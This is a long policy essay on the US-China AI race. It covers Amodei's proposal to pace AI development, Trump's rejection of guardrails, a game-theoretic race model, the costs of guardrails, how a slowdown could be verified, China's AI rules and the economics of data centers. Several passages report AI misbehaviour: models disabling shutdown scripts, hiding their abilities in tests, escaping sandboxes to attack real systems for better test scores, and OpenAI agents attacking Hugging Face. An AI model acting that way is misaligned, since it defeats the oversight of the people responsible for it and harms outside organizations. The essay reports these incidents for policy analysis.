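3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

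Embedded evaluators slow nothing down by themselves. They make it possible to tell whether a company that promised to slow down has done so.

The second step would leave Chinese developers free to continue at full speed, so Amodei wrote that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If American companies slowed down by more than that, he wrote, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

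He thought this would be disastrous, and *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons. Chinese developers would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones.

Amodei also wanted to extend the American lead. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also called for action against unauthorized distillation and for better security at AI companies. Anthropic had long held this position. Testifying for the company before a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor"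 that could let China close the gap.

Amodei therefore shares Trump's premise that losing to China would be terrible, but disagrees about whether the country can give up some of its lead for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again rejected stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable". On 7 December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a verifiable global pause that included China.

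He believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but his plan's ceiling lets American companies give up only a few months. A slowdown as long as the lead would leave the two countries level, so companies would have to stop well short of the ceiling to preserve the lead, as he promises. The plan can provide a year or two only if export controls slow China down a great deal or if China joins the slowdown.

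Lifland (2026) makes a similar criticism in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate one. If Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

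Altman responded differently to the competition argument, writing that competitive pressure should not justify recklessness. That principle would apply even if caution reduced the American lead. It is reasonable, and few people would openly reject it. But Altman did not say which practices are reckless, so Trump could accept the principle and still deny that American companies are breaking it.

His phrase "American competitive pressure" may refer just to rivalry among American companies. That is easier to solve than rivalry with China, because Congress can bind every American company at once. Grech (2026) complained in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the position after Trump attacked it.

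### What three months of safety work would cost

The effect of guardrails on the US lead depends heavily on China's response. As an invented example, suppose the United States is eight months ahead and American developers spend three months on safety without making their models more capable. If Chinese developers keep going at full speed, the US lead falls to five months.

Now suppose half of China's progress comes from copying American models. With nothing new to copy, Chinese developers make only a month and a half of progress in those three months, and the lead shrinks to six and a half months. If both countries slow down equally, the lead stays at eight months.

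Eight months is at the high end of the estimates for 2026, so the table also shows a lead of four months.

| While American developers spend three months on safety | Lead left from 8 months | Lead left from 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| China keeps full speed | 5 months | 1 month |
| Half of China's progress depends on copying | 6.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Both countries slow down equally | 8 months | 4 months |

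Nobody knows how much Chinese progress depends on copying. The essay *America First* cites a rough estimate by Gavin Leech, an independent researcher. It also suggests, in what it calls speculation, that slowing American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere too.

The middle row probably also overstates the American lead in the short run. A developer eight months behind still has eight months of American progress to copy, so it would not slow down as soon as the Americans did. Stopping distillation, as Amodei wants, would slow Chinese developers by preventing them from copying, but an American slowdown would then hold them back less.

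The bottom row is best for the United States, but China has little reason to accept it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. If that failed, Washington might have to offer China part of the lead, and the result would fall somewhere between the rows.

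The example treats every month as equally valuable, which would be wrong if AI research were speeding up. It also assumes that American companies would lose no time without guardrails, but OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 through failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release. OpenAI also had to notify more than 100 organizations that its agents had misbehaved.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) uses these setbacks to argue that the United States might lose little or no time by adopting a steadier pace. That is possible, but he does not estimate how many of the setbacks a slower pace would have prevented. He also notes that China could wipe out much of the lead overnight by stealing a model or the secrets behind it. American companies are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign government, and he thinks pacing would give them time to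 improve their security.

### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the same problem in the abstract, with several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk of disaster). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, everyone suffers equally.

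The model also includes *enmity*, a measure of how much each team would mind another team winning safely. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. Call the leader's safety *s*, its lead in capability Δ and the enmity *e*. The follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. This gives it a chance of about *s* − Δ of winning safely, which is worth 1. If it stays behind, the leader wins safely with probability *s*, which the follower values at only 1 − *e*. Overtaking pays if

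*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or, rearranged, *es* > Δ.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level no higher than Δ/*e* if it wants to keep the follower from gambling. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, this limit is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the limit rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

At full enmity, the leader can slow down for safety by as much as its lead, but no more, which is Amodei's ceiling. With less enmity, it can slow down further, because the follower has less reason to risk a disaster to win. Presenting AI as a race that decides everything may therefore make the race more dangerous, since it encourages each side to treat the other's victory as a catastrophe.

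The model's most surprising result is that giving the teams more information can make disaster more likely. Suppose that two bitter rivals each have a capability chosen at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If both know everything, the average lead is a third, so the average safety level falls to a third and the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds. A team that knows it is close behind has a reason to take risks, and the leader has to cut safety in response. With more than two teams, the danger generally grows.

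Inspections could still be a good idea. In the model, the harmful information is about who is ahead, and inspectors could check whether both sides were keeping an agreement without publishing a ranking. The model leaves out agreements, copying, theft and export controls. It also assumes that there is a single finish line and that all safety work slows a team down. Most importantly, it assumes that the teams agree about how dangerous AI is. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax would see no reason to slow down for safety, however large his lead.

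### What different guardrails cost

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of AI safety rules, mainly California's law on frontier AI and a similar bill in New York. Such laws require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether a model could help cause mass casualties and tell the government if it could.

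He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, another nonprofit that tests models, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed that a company like OpenAI would spend $25 million on similar work. Before OpenAI released GPT-6, he expected it to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. He guessed that outside safety audits and a system for tracking the location of chips might add another 1%.

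Alexander assumed that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China. If rules raised the cost of training by 2%, an American company could still train a model 9.8 times the size of China's best, instead of ten times.

These are one blogger's estimates, and the 1% figure comes from private conversations. But even if the true figure were five times as high, the advantage would still be more than ninefold. A better objection is that the argument about China concerns time, which money measures poorly, because paying for more testers does not always make a test finish sooner.

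How much a guardrail delays a company depends on what the company may do while it waits. A 30-day government test of a finished model shortens the lead only slightly, because the company continues its research during the test. Embedded evaluators need not delay anything unless someone can order the company to stop. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block the training or internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release, and using that power could shorten the lead much more.

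In November Amodei proposed deliberately slowing AI development to keep AI from building its own successors without human involvement. A company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones.

Lifland modeled the delay this would cause if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. The median delay was about two months for AI that can do all AI research, and three and a half to five months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. If China lost no time, the second delay could use up a lead of three or four months. Lifland stresses how uncertain these forecasts are.

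He also modeled two smaller measures. A 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic agreed to try, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if it stayed in force throughout. Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates that delay. The shorter measure causes the longer delay because it applies to every new model and so slows the loop in which AI improves AI, whereas research continues while a training run is postponed.

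A waiting period is meant to slow progress, so the same delay that improves safety also reduces the American lead. Trump's claim that guardrails would slow American companies is right about waiting periods but mostly wrong about reporting and testing requirements, which are much more common in actual legislation.

Other policies could affect the lead far more than guardrails that add 2% to costs. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut that to 10 times, and selling China advanced chips could cut it to about twice. These projections came before Beijing restricted imports and Nvidia stopped its sales, so the worst case did not happen.

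Alexander also thinks that rules on the use of AI could do more harm than rules on frontier models. He cites a 2024 Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and businesses to check every year whether the AI they use to make decisions discriminates. A giant company can absorb the fixed cost of these checks, but a small one may decide not to use AI at all. China hopes to win by using AI across its economy, so slower adoption in America could matter more than a slightly weaker model.

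Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* disputes Scott's view that China mostly follows. It points to China's lead in electric cars, solar panels and 5G, and to Beijing's record of moving capital quickly when it sees an opportunity. If Beijing decided that superintelligence was close, China might catch up faster than its recent record suggests. That is a good reason to be careful about limiting the speed of AI development, but it gives little reason to expect a reporting rule to shrink the American lead much.

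Some guardrails might even protect the US lead. California's law makes developers report how they secure unreleased models, which could help keep out spies as well as hackers. A system for tracking chips could help enforce an international agreement and would make smuggling harder in the meantime.

### Can a country be far ahead and have no time to spare?

Trump says America leads "by a lot" but fears that new rules would let China win. These claims seem to conflict, but the best reply is that America is far ahead in computing power and only a few months ahead in models. If AI is about to speed up its own development, the smaller lead may decide the race, and America could lose by pausing despite its advantage in computing power.

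Parrack draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one, somewhat above other estimates, and thinks it matters more than a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Because extra researchers get in one another's way, the American company's research might be only 1.9 times as fast.

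At that speed, an American company that had lost its whole lead would be three months ahead again in a little over three months, so the country could regain any lead it lost through pacing. But if American companies already had such an advantage, their lead should be growing quickly, and British testers found that it had shrunk since the start of 2025. Copying may explain the difference, or the advantage may appear only once AI does most of the research. Parrack's figure is a forecast that the evidence does not yet support.

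His argument about the use of AI is stronger. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and uses half of it for research, while the United States has nine units and also uses half a unit for research. The United States then has 8.5 units left to run AI across its economy and armed forces, and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run far more of them. China might reduce this advantage by pooling its computing power in one national project, which competing American companies could not easily do.

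The value of a lead also depends on how the country uses it. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei imagined a two-year lead and suggested spending six months of it on making AI safe. The same share of a four-month lead would be one month. A skeptic could reply that the country should save its lead for a more dangerous stage. Amodei thinks that stage has begun, and safety research takes time, so waiting also has risks. The two sides could reasonably disagree about when to spend the lead, but being ahead provides no safety if the country never spends any of it.

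### Objections to the race itself

Some critics think Amodei concedes too much to Trump by accepting that there is a race to win. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead. A higher benchmark score does not by itself produce drones, which also need minerals, factories, engineers and an army that knows how to use them.

Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but he assumes that China's AI would obey the Chinese government. He could answer that both outcomes are possible and that he wants to prevent both. Still, if control is as uncertain as he says, winning the race would not guarantee that the United States could control the AI it built.

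The race might also cause the conflict that each side wants to deter. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that Beijing might act against Taiwan, where American companies have their best chips made, if it believed those companies were close to a decisive breakthrough. It also cites Amodei's own 2017 warning that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". On this view, a longer lead can add to the danger by giving the country that is behind a reason to act before it is too late.

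Shultz objects that Amodei gives no evidence that Chinese developers care less about alignment. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to Stan. Chinese researchers complained that Amodei wanted both cooperation and containment.

Amodei wants both to withhold chips from China and to pace AI development, but these goals can conflict. Withholding chips could lengthen the American lead, which would give companies more time for safety, and could give Washington something to offer in a negotiation. But it may also convince Beijing that pacing is a way to keep China behind, and the year or two Amodei hopes for probably depends on China slowing down as well.

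## Does China benefit from American restraint, and does it restrain itself?

China could gain from some American guardrails, but its officials did not publicly welcome the September calls for a slowdown. Beijing has more binding rules for chatbots than Washington, but they mostly concern what AI tells the public and do little about the loss of control over AI that Amodei fears. China shows no sign of slowing down alone. It is unclear whether it would slow down with the United States, because the two governments have barely begun to talk about AI.

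### How Beijing reacted in September

Trump wrote on 14 September that only China was happy about what AI's opponents were doing. The day before, the state-run Global Times had called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Asked about the essay on the same day as Trump's post, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

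Guo was more conciliatory a day later, when Bloomberg asked him to elaborate. He said AI's rapid development made it all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026). He did not endorse slowing down. China holds that no country or company can solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should lead, according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026).

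Chinese media also answered Trump. In the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) responded to his remark that whoever wins AI wins, writing that declaring a winner would not make the shared risks disappear. The news site Guancha called Trump's remark about China a smear in *特朗普竟污蔑：令人作呕的阴谋，只有中国会高兴* (2026), an article carried by 凤凰网.

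Two days after Chen's article, the same newspaper published Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), which reported that Chinese experts saw both American camps as trying to contain China. One of them, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said, in the fuller text in Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026).

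These statements are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately felt, since a government pleased to see a rival hesitate would have good reason to hide it. But Beijing also had an obvious reason to be displeased, because Amodei wanted to tighten limits on China's access to chips. It might have responded more warmly to a slowdown without tighter limits.

Trump also hinted that China was behind the criticism of AI, but he offered no evidence on 14 September. Beijing is unlikely to have directed the executives' warnings, because Amodei's essay asked Washington to withhold chips from China, and Chinese state media attacked it. This does not settle the separate accusation that China has covertly encouraged local protests against data centers.

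### When American restraint helps China

Trump could find some support for rejecting guardrails in the aftermath of the July attack on Hugging Face, an American AI company. The company analyzed the break-in with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

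Trump's own policy may have a similar effect. According to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the administration's unpublished testing framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, so they face fewer restrictions in the United States than American models do. A customer who cannot get the newest American model can still download a Chinese one. This is a good argument against rules that apply only to American models, but the government could also fix the problem by testing Chinese models.

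Pacing would let Chinese developers catch up to some extent, but Chinese officials also see American models as a danger to China. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote on 13 September that Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that he listed six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime.

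The Center for American Progress suspects that Communist Party leaders worry more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model than about their own developers, whom they believe they can control. If so, American caution would benefit China partly by making it safer. Americans would be safer too, so this benefit to China is no reason for Trump to refuse guardrails.

### The rules China already has

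China regulates public AI services more heavily than the United States does. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilize people. The service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and with hidden data in the file.

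Registration works much like the licensing that Trump's June order disclaimed. Chinese developers narrowed the American lead while subject to registration, which counts against the idea that any regulation would make a country lose the AI race. They might have moved faster without it, though nobody knows by how much.

These rules mostly concern information and political control. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China. They would therefore not cover a Chinese equivalent of the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face, just as the June order did not cover the prototype itself.

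Chinese authorities deal with the risk of losing control of AI mainly through guidance. A 2024 framework drawn up under the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, said that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in the AI's intelligence.

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September, the day Trump called the danger a hoax. The committee wrote that AI was already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and called for vigilance about whether the technology would advance beyond people's ability to foresee and control it.

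The committee also described models that had disabled shutdown scripts or hidden their abilities during tests. It wrote that some had broken out of isolation and attacked real systems to improve their test scores. It named no company, but its account of these attacks closely matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

However, TC260 also called promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and listed foreign export controls as a security risk. It recommended safety measures but set no limit on the speed of development.

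In May 2026, the regulator and other Chinese agencies issued more specific guidelines for AI agents, telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior and giving users the final say over an agent's decisions. According to The Straits Times, Chinese standards also let developers commission outside safety assessments, but China, unlike Amodei, has not proposed embedding evaluators in companies.

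Chinese developers have the same trouble containing their models as American developers do. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the sandbox in which the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it.

### Do official warnings restrain Chinese developers?

Trump claimed on 14 September that Xi had "just announced" a policy of letting AI develop unhindered. The closest match may be a proposal Xi made at a summit in New Delhi that weekend. He offered an "open source and inclusive AI initiative" to the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026). But a country can share open models with others and still regulate AI, and in July Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control".

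Official language became stronger in November. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the danger of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI might pursue aims people never intended and could even wipe out humanity.

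Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports his view but notes that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a sign of a change in policy. The essay did not call for slowing down.

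Chinese developers talk openly about the self-improvement that worries Amodei. Z.AI (Zhipu) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. That would help explain why they are less alarmed.

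Parekh (2026), in *AI*, looked for Chinese counterparts to the essays in which heads of American AI companies warn about their own technology, and concluded there were none. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, rejected American calls for a slowdown. "Development is paramount," he said, according to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. He wanted rules to make AI trustworthy without holding the technology back.

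Beijing's warnings therefore seem to have done little so far to restrain Chinese developers of frontier models. But the Chinese government can restrain its companies when it decides to, and it has already put another aim ahead of AI progress by restricting imports of Nvidia's H200 chips for the sake of self-reliance. It would probably do the same for safety if it came to see a frontier model as a threat to the party's rule.

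### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. When reporters asked Trump which ones, he replied, "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. They signed nothing on AI, though officials said the two governments were considering regular talks.

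American officials wanted those talks to lead to cooperation on monitoring AI-driven cyberattacks, and suggested that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information. Around the start of September, China's state broadcaster published two conditions, which observers widely took to be Beijing's. The first was to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. The second was that the United States show that any rules bound its own companies equally, and subject those companies to outside audits.

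The United States has done less to meet the second condition than the Center for American Progress thinks. The Center considers it mostly met, citing investigations by state attorneys general and an Illinois law, but that law will require independent audits only from 2028, and the federal government's framework was still secret. American guardrails would go further toward meeting the condition, so by refusing them Trump also makes it harder to find out whether China would reciprocate.

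Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, said afterward that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue, planned another for November and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. He told Newsweek that the countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" (*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026). The channel could be useful if one country's AI agents attacked a company in the other, because the targeted country's government might assume the attack was deliberate if it could not quickly learn the cause.

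The two leaders met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs. Neither government has published a text of what they agreed.

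### What verification would require

Under an agreement to slow down, each country would need a way to verify that the other was complying. Verification is harder for AI than for missiles, which inspectors can count, because a finished model is a file that someone can copy.

Inspectors would first need to locate the chips. This is feasible for the largest data centers, because they use enormous amounts of electricity, but harder for smuggled chips and computing power that companies rent abroad.

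They would also need to know whether the chips are training new models or only running existing ones for customers. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the record, then repeat parts of the training to confirm that the record was genuine.

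Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a developer secretly uses 5% of its chips for a forbidden training run, and an inspector examines 60 chips at random. The chance that none of the 60 was used for the run is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of catching the developer. But this works only for chips the inspector knows about. To find a forbidden run at a hidden site, each country would have to rely on its spies and on whistleblowers.

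The waiting period Amodei proposed in November would be even harder to verify, because it limits how a company uses a finished model in its own research, and outsiders can see little of that use. Inspectors would need to work inside the company and see its internal records, much like the embedded evaluators in his plan.

Each government has reasons to refuse such inspectors. Washington accuses Chinese developers of copying American models through disguised subscriptions, so it is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors work inside Anthropic. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists hidden backdoors in chips among the risks to AI, and a monitoring device in an American chip would look much like one. Inspectors from other countries might be more acceptable, but they would still see valuable secrets.

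The dispute over chips adds to the distrust. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that each country wants to keep the other from gaining a technological chokehold over it. She asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Washington could offer to ease those restrictions in return for a slowdown, but no such deal has become public.

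Some steps need much less trust. The Center for American Progress suggests that both countries publish their research on aligning and controlling AI. Even if China published nothing, the United States could benefit from publishing its own research if that made Chinese models less likely to escape control. Publishing would not slow either country down, and it might help them agree on what the danger is.

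### Would China refuse to slow down?

China would almost certainly refuse to slow down alone, or on terms written by American companies. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to such a pause and regarded AI as a "core sovereignty capability", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Gao's remarks and the order of priorities in TC260's framework fit this view. Trump's premise is therefore a well-supported objection to an American slowdown without any commitment from China.

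The premise is much weaker as an objection to a joint slowdown. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was predicting China's response to an offer that the United States has not made, as far as public accounts of the talks show. Chinese leaders have expressed some of the same fears as Amodei, but they have not said they would accept slower development or foreign inspectors. Ma's remark about companies that want only others to slow down could apply to both governments. Neither can learn much about the other's intentions until one of them proposes terms.

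## Is AI the golden goose, and do voters agree?

AI investment has become one of the largest sources of American economic growth, so Trump has good grounds for calling it a golden goose. But much of the equipment comes from abroad, and towns with data centers get few permanent jobs from them. In 2026 polls, most Americans opposed a data center near their homes and thought AI was developing too fast. When pollsters asked them to weigh safety against staying ahead of China, more people usually chose safety, though the margin depended on the wording.

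### From data centers to AI

In the fable, a farmer owns a goose that lays golden eggs. He kills it to get all the gold at once, but finds none inside and gets no more eggs. For Trump, the goose is the AI industry, the eggs are jobs and tax revenue, and Americans who object to the industry are about to kill it.

Trump was making the economic case for AI before he used the phrase "golden goose". *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers* (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026) quoted him on 20 August calling the jobs and taxes "enormous". In a radio interview that aired three days later, he said that communities refusing a data center were making a mistake because plenty of others wanted one (Deutscher, 2026, *Trump defends AI data center buildout amid pushback*).

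Trump used the golden goose metaphor in a 31 August post that called communities that don't build data centers "backwards and poor". He promised towns that accepted them "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place". He also wrote that "China could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards’*. Two weeks later, he applied both the metaphor and the complaint about China to AI as a whole.

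His August argument has a weak point. If a town refuses a data center that plenty of other places want, the money goes elsewhere in the country and China gains nothing. China benefits only if so many places refuse that the United States builds fewer data centers overall.

That was becoming more plausible. In the first three months of 2026, 75 projects worth about $130 billion fell through, according to figures from the research group Data Center Watch cited in Childs (2026), *Trump Lashes Out at Data Centre Opponents*. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* reports that more than 530 counties and municipalities had restricted or banned data centers. In July New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, and Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused new projects there too. Some of the lost projects may have moved elsewhere, but moving gets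 harder when whole states halt new projects.

### How much growth comes from AI?

Investment in computing infrastructure for AI reached about 1.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% a year earlier. Gioino (2026) reports these figures from Epoch AI in *Trump calls data center opponents ‘backwards and poor’*. In an economy of roughly $31 trillion, 1.4% is about $430 billion a year.

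Gioino also cites the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which attributed 39% of GDP growth through the third quarter of 2025 to information-processing equipment, a bigger share than during the dot-com boom. Data centers contributed more to growth than consumer spending did, although consumer spending makes up about two-thirds of the economy. A sector's contribution to growth depends on how much its spending increases, and data center spending grew rapidly while consumer spending rose slowly.

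Both the 1.4% and the 39% are calculated without subtracting imports. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. If a company spends $1 billion on a data center, including $600 million on chips from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 billion and imports by $600 million, so American GDP grows by only $400 million.

A rough calculation sets GDP in early 2025 at 100 and assumes it grew by 5% over the next year, before adjusting for inflation. AI computing rose from 0.7% to 1.4% of GDP, or from 0.7 to about 1.5 on this scale. That increase is about 15% of the year's growth. If half of the equipment came from abroad, the share falls to about 8%. This is well below 39%, partly because the St. Louis figure covers an earlier period and all information-processing equipment, including computers unrelated to AI.

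Even 8% is a lot for one kind of investment, and the calculation leaves out the money that construction workers and chip designers go on to spend. It also doesn't account for the fact that, without AI, some of the money, electricians and electricity would have gone into other projects, so the economy would not have lost the whole contribution.

The companies planned to keep spending. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the largest American technology companies had set aside a record sum. OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio alone includes a $33 billion power plant, and Meta raised the number of power plants for its Louisiana site from three to ten, according to Deutscher. But AI investment adds directly to growth only if it rises each year, so spending the same huge amount next year as this year would add nothing directly.

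Most of this spending is also a cost, and the payoff would be productivity gains, which come when businesses use AI to produce more with the same workers. According to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026), the administration is betting on such gains. The investment figures cannot show whether those gains will come, since a data center adds to GDP during construction even if nobody later finds a profitable use for it.

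A productivity gain can also hurt some workers. Gioino notes that nearly 200 economists and researchers warned in July that AI could displace workers on a large scale over the next decade. If they are right, the country could get richer while many voters see only the layoffs.

### The stock market's share

Americans also depend on AI through the stock market. The S&P 500 fell 0.5% on 14 September even though more of its stocks rose than fell, because the index gives more weight to more valuable companies, and AI companies are among the most valuable. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% that day. If Nvidia still made up about 7% of the index, as it did in 2025, its drop took about 0.24% off the index, almost half of the total fall.

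A larger fall could hurt the wider economy, because people spend less when their savings shrink. David Sacks warned in November 2025 that a "reversal" on AI investment could spur a recession, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. By May, according to a headline on Fortune's *Data centers* page, he was saying that stopping AI progress "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy".

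Sacks's later claim is an exaggeration, since computing infrastructure for AI was about 1.4% of GDP. His warning about a recession is reasonable, though, because a collapse in investment would hit construction, chipmakers and share prices together. Investment could also collapse without guardrails, if investors decided AI would not earn back what companies were spending on it.

The market's reaction on 14 September was much milder than that. Chipmakers fell, but cybersecurity firms such as CrowdStrike rose 15% or more, according to Roytburg. Investors seem to have expected a slowdown to shift value between technology companies more than to destroy it.

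### What does a town get?

The jobs Trump promises exist mainly during construction. A $10 billion campus in Lebanon, Indiana, employs more than 4,000 workers at the height of construction but will keep only around 300, according to Gioino. That is about $33 million for each permanent job. OpenAI expects its Ohio campus to create 35,000 construction jobs over six years and then employ about 2,500 people. Construction jobs are still worth having, though a town can't count on them to make it rich in twenty years. Building-trade unions have become some of the industry's most important allies.

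Tax revenue is a better argument for data centers. In Quincy, Washington, they account for more than half of the local property-tax base. The investor Gavin Baker cited Quincy in a case for data centers that Jensen Huang helped spread, according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026). But at least ten states each lose more than $100 million a year through tax breaks for data centers, so a town can gain while the state's other taxpayers cover part of the cost. Whether a state gains overall depends on whether the companies would have come without the tax breaks.

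Households notice electricity prices most. Power bills have risen 40% since 2021, and data centers accounted for about half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025. The independent monitor of PJM, a large regional grid operator, has tied $23 billion in price increases through 2028 to demand from data centers. Data centers are only one cause of higher bills, but they raise prices for people who live far from the towns that collect the centers' property taxes.

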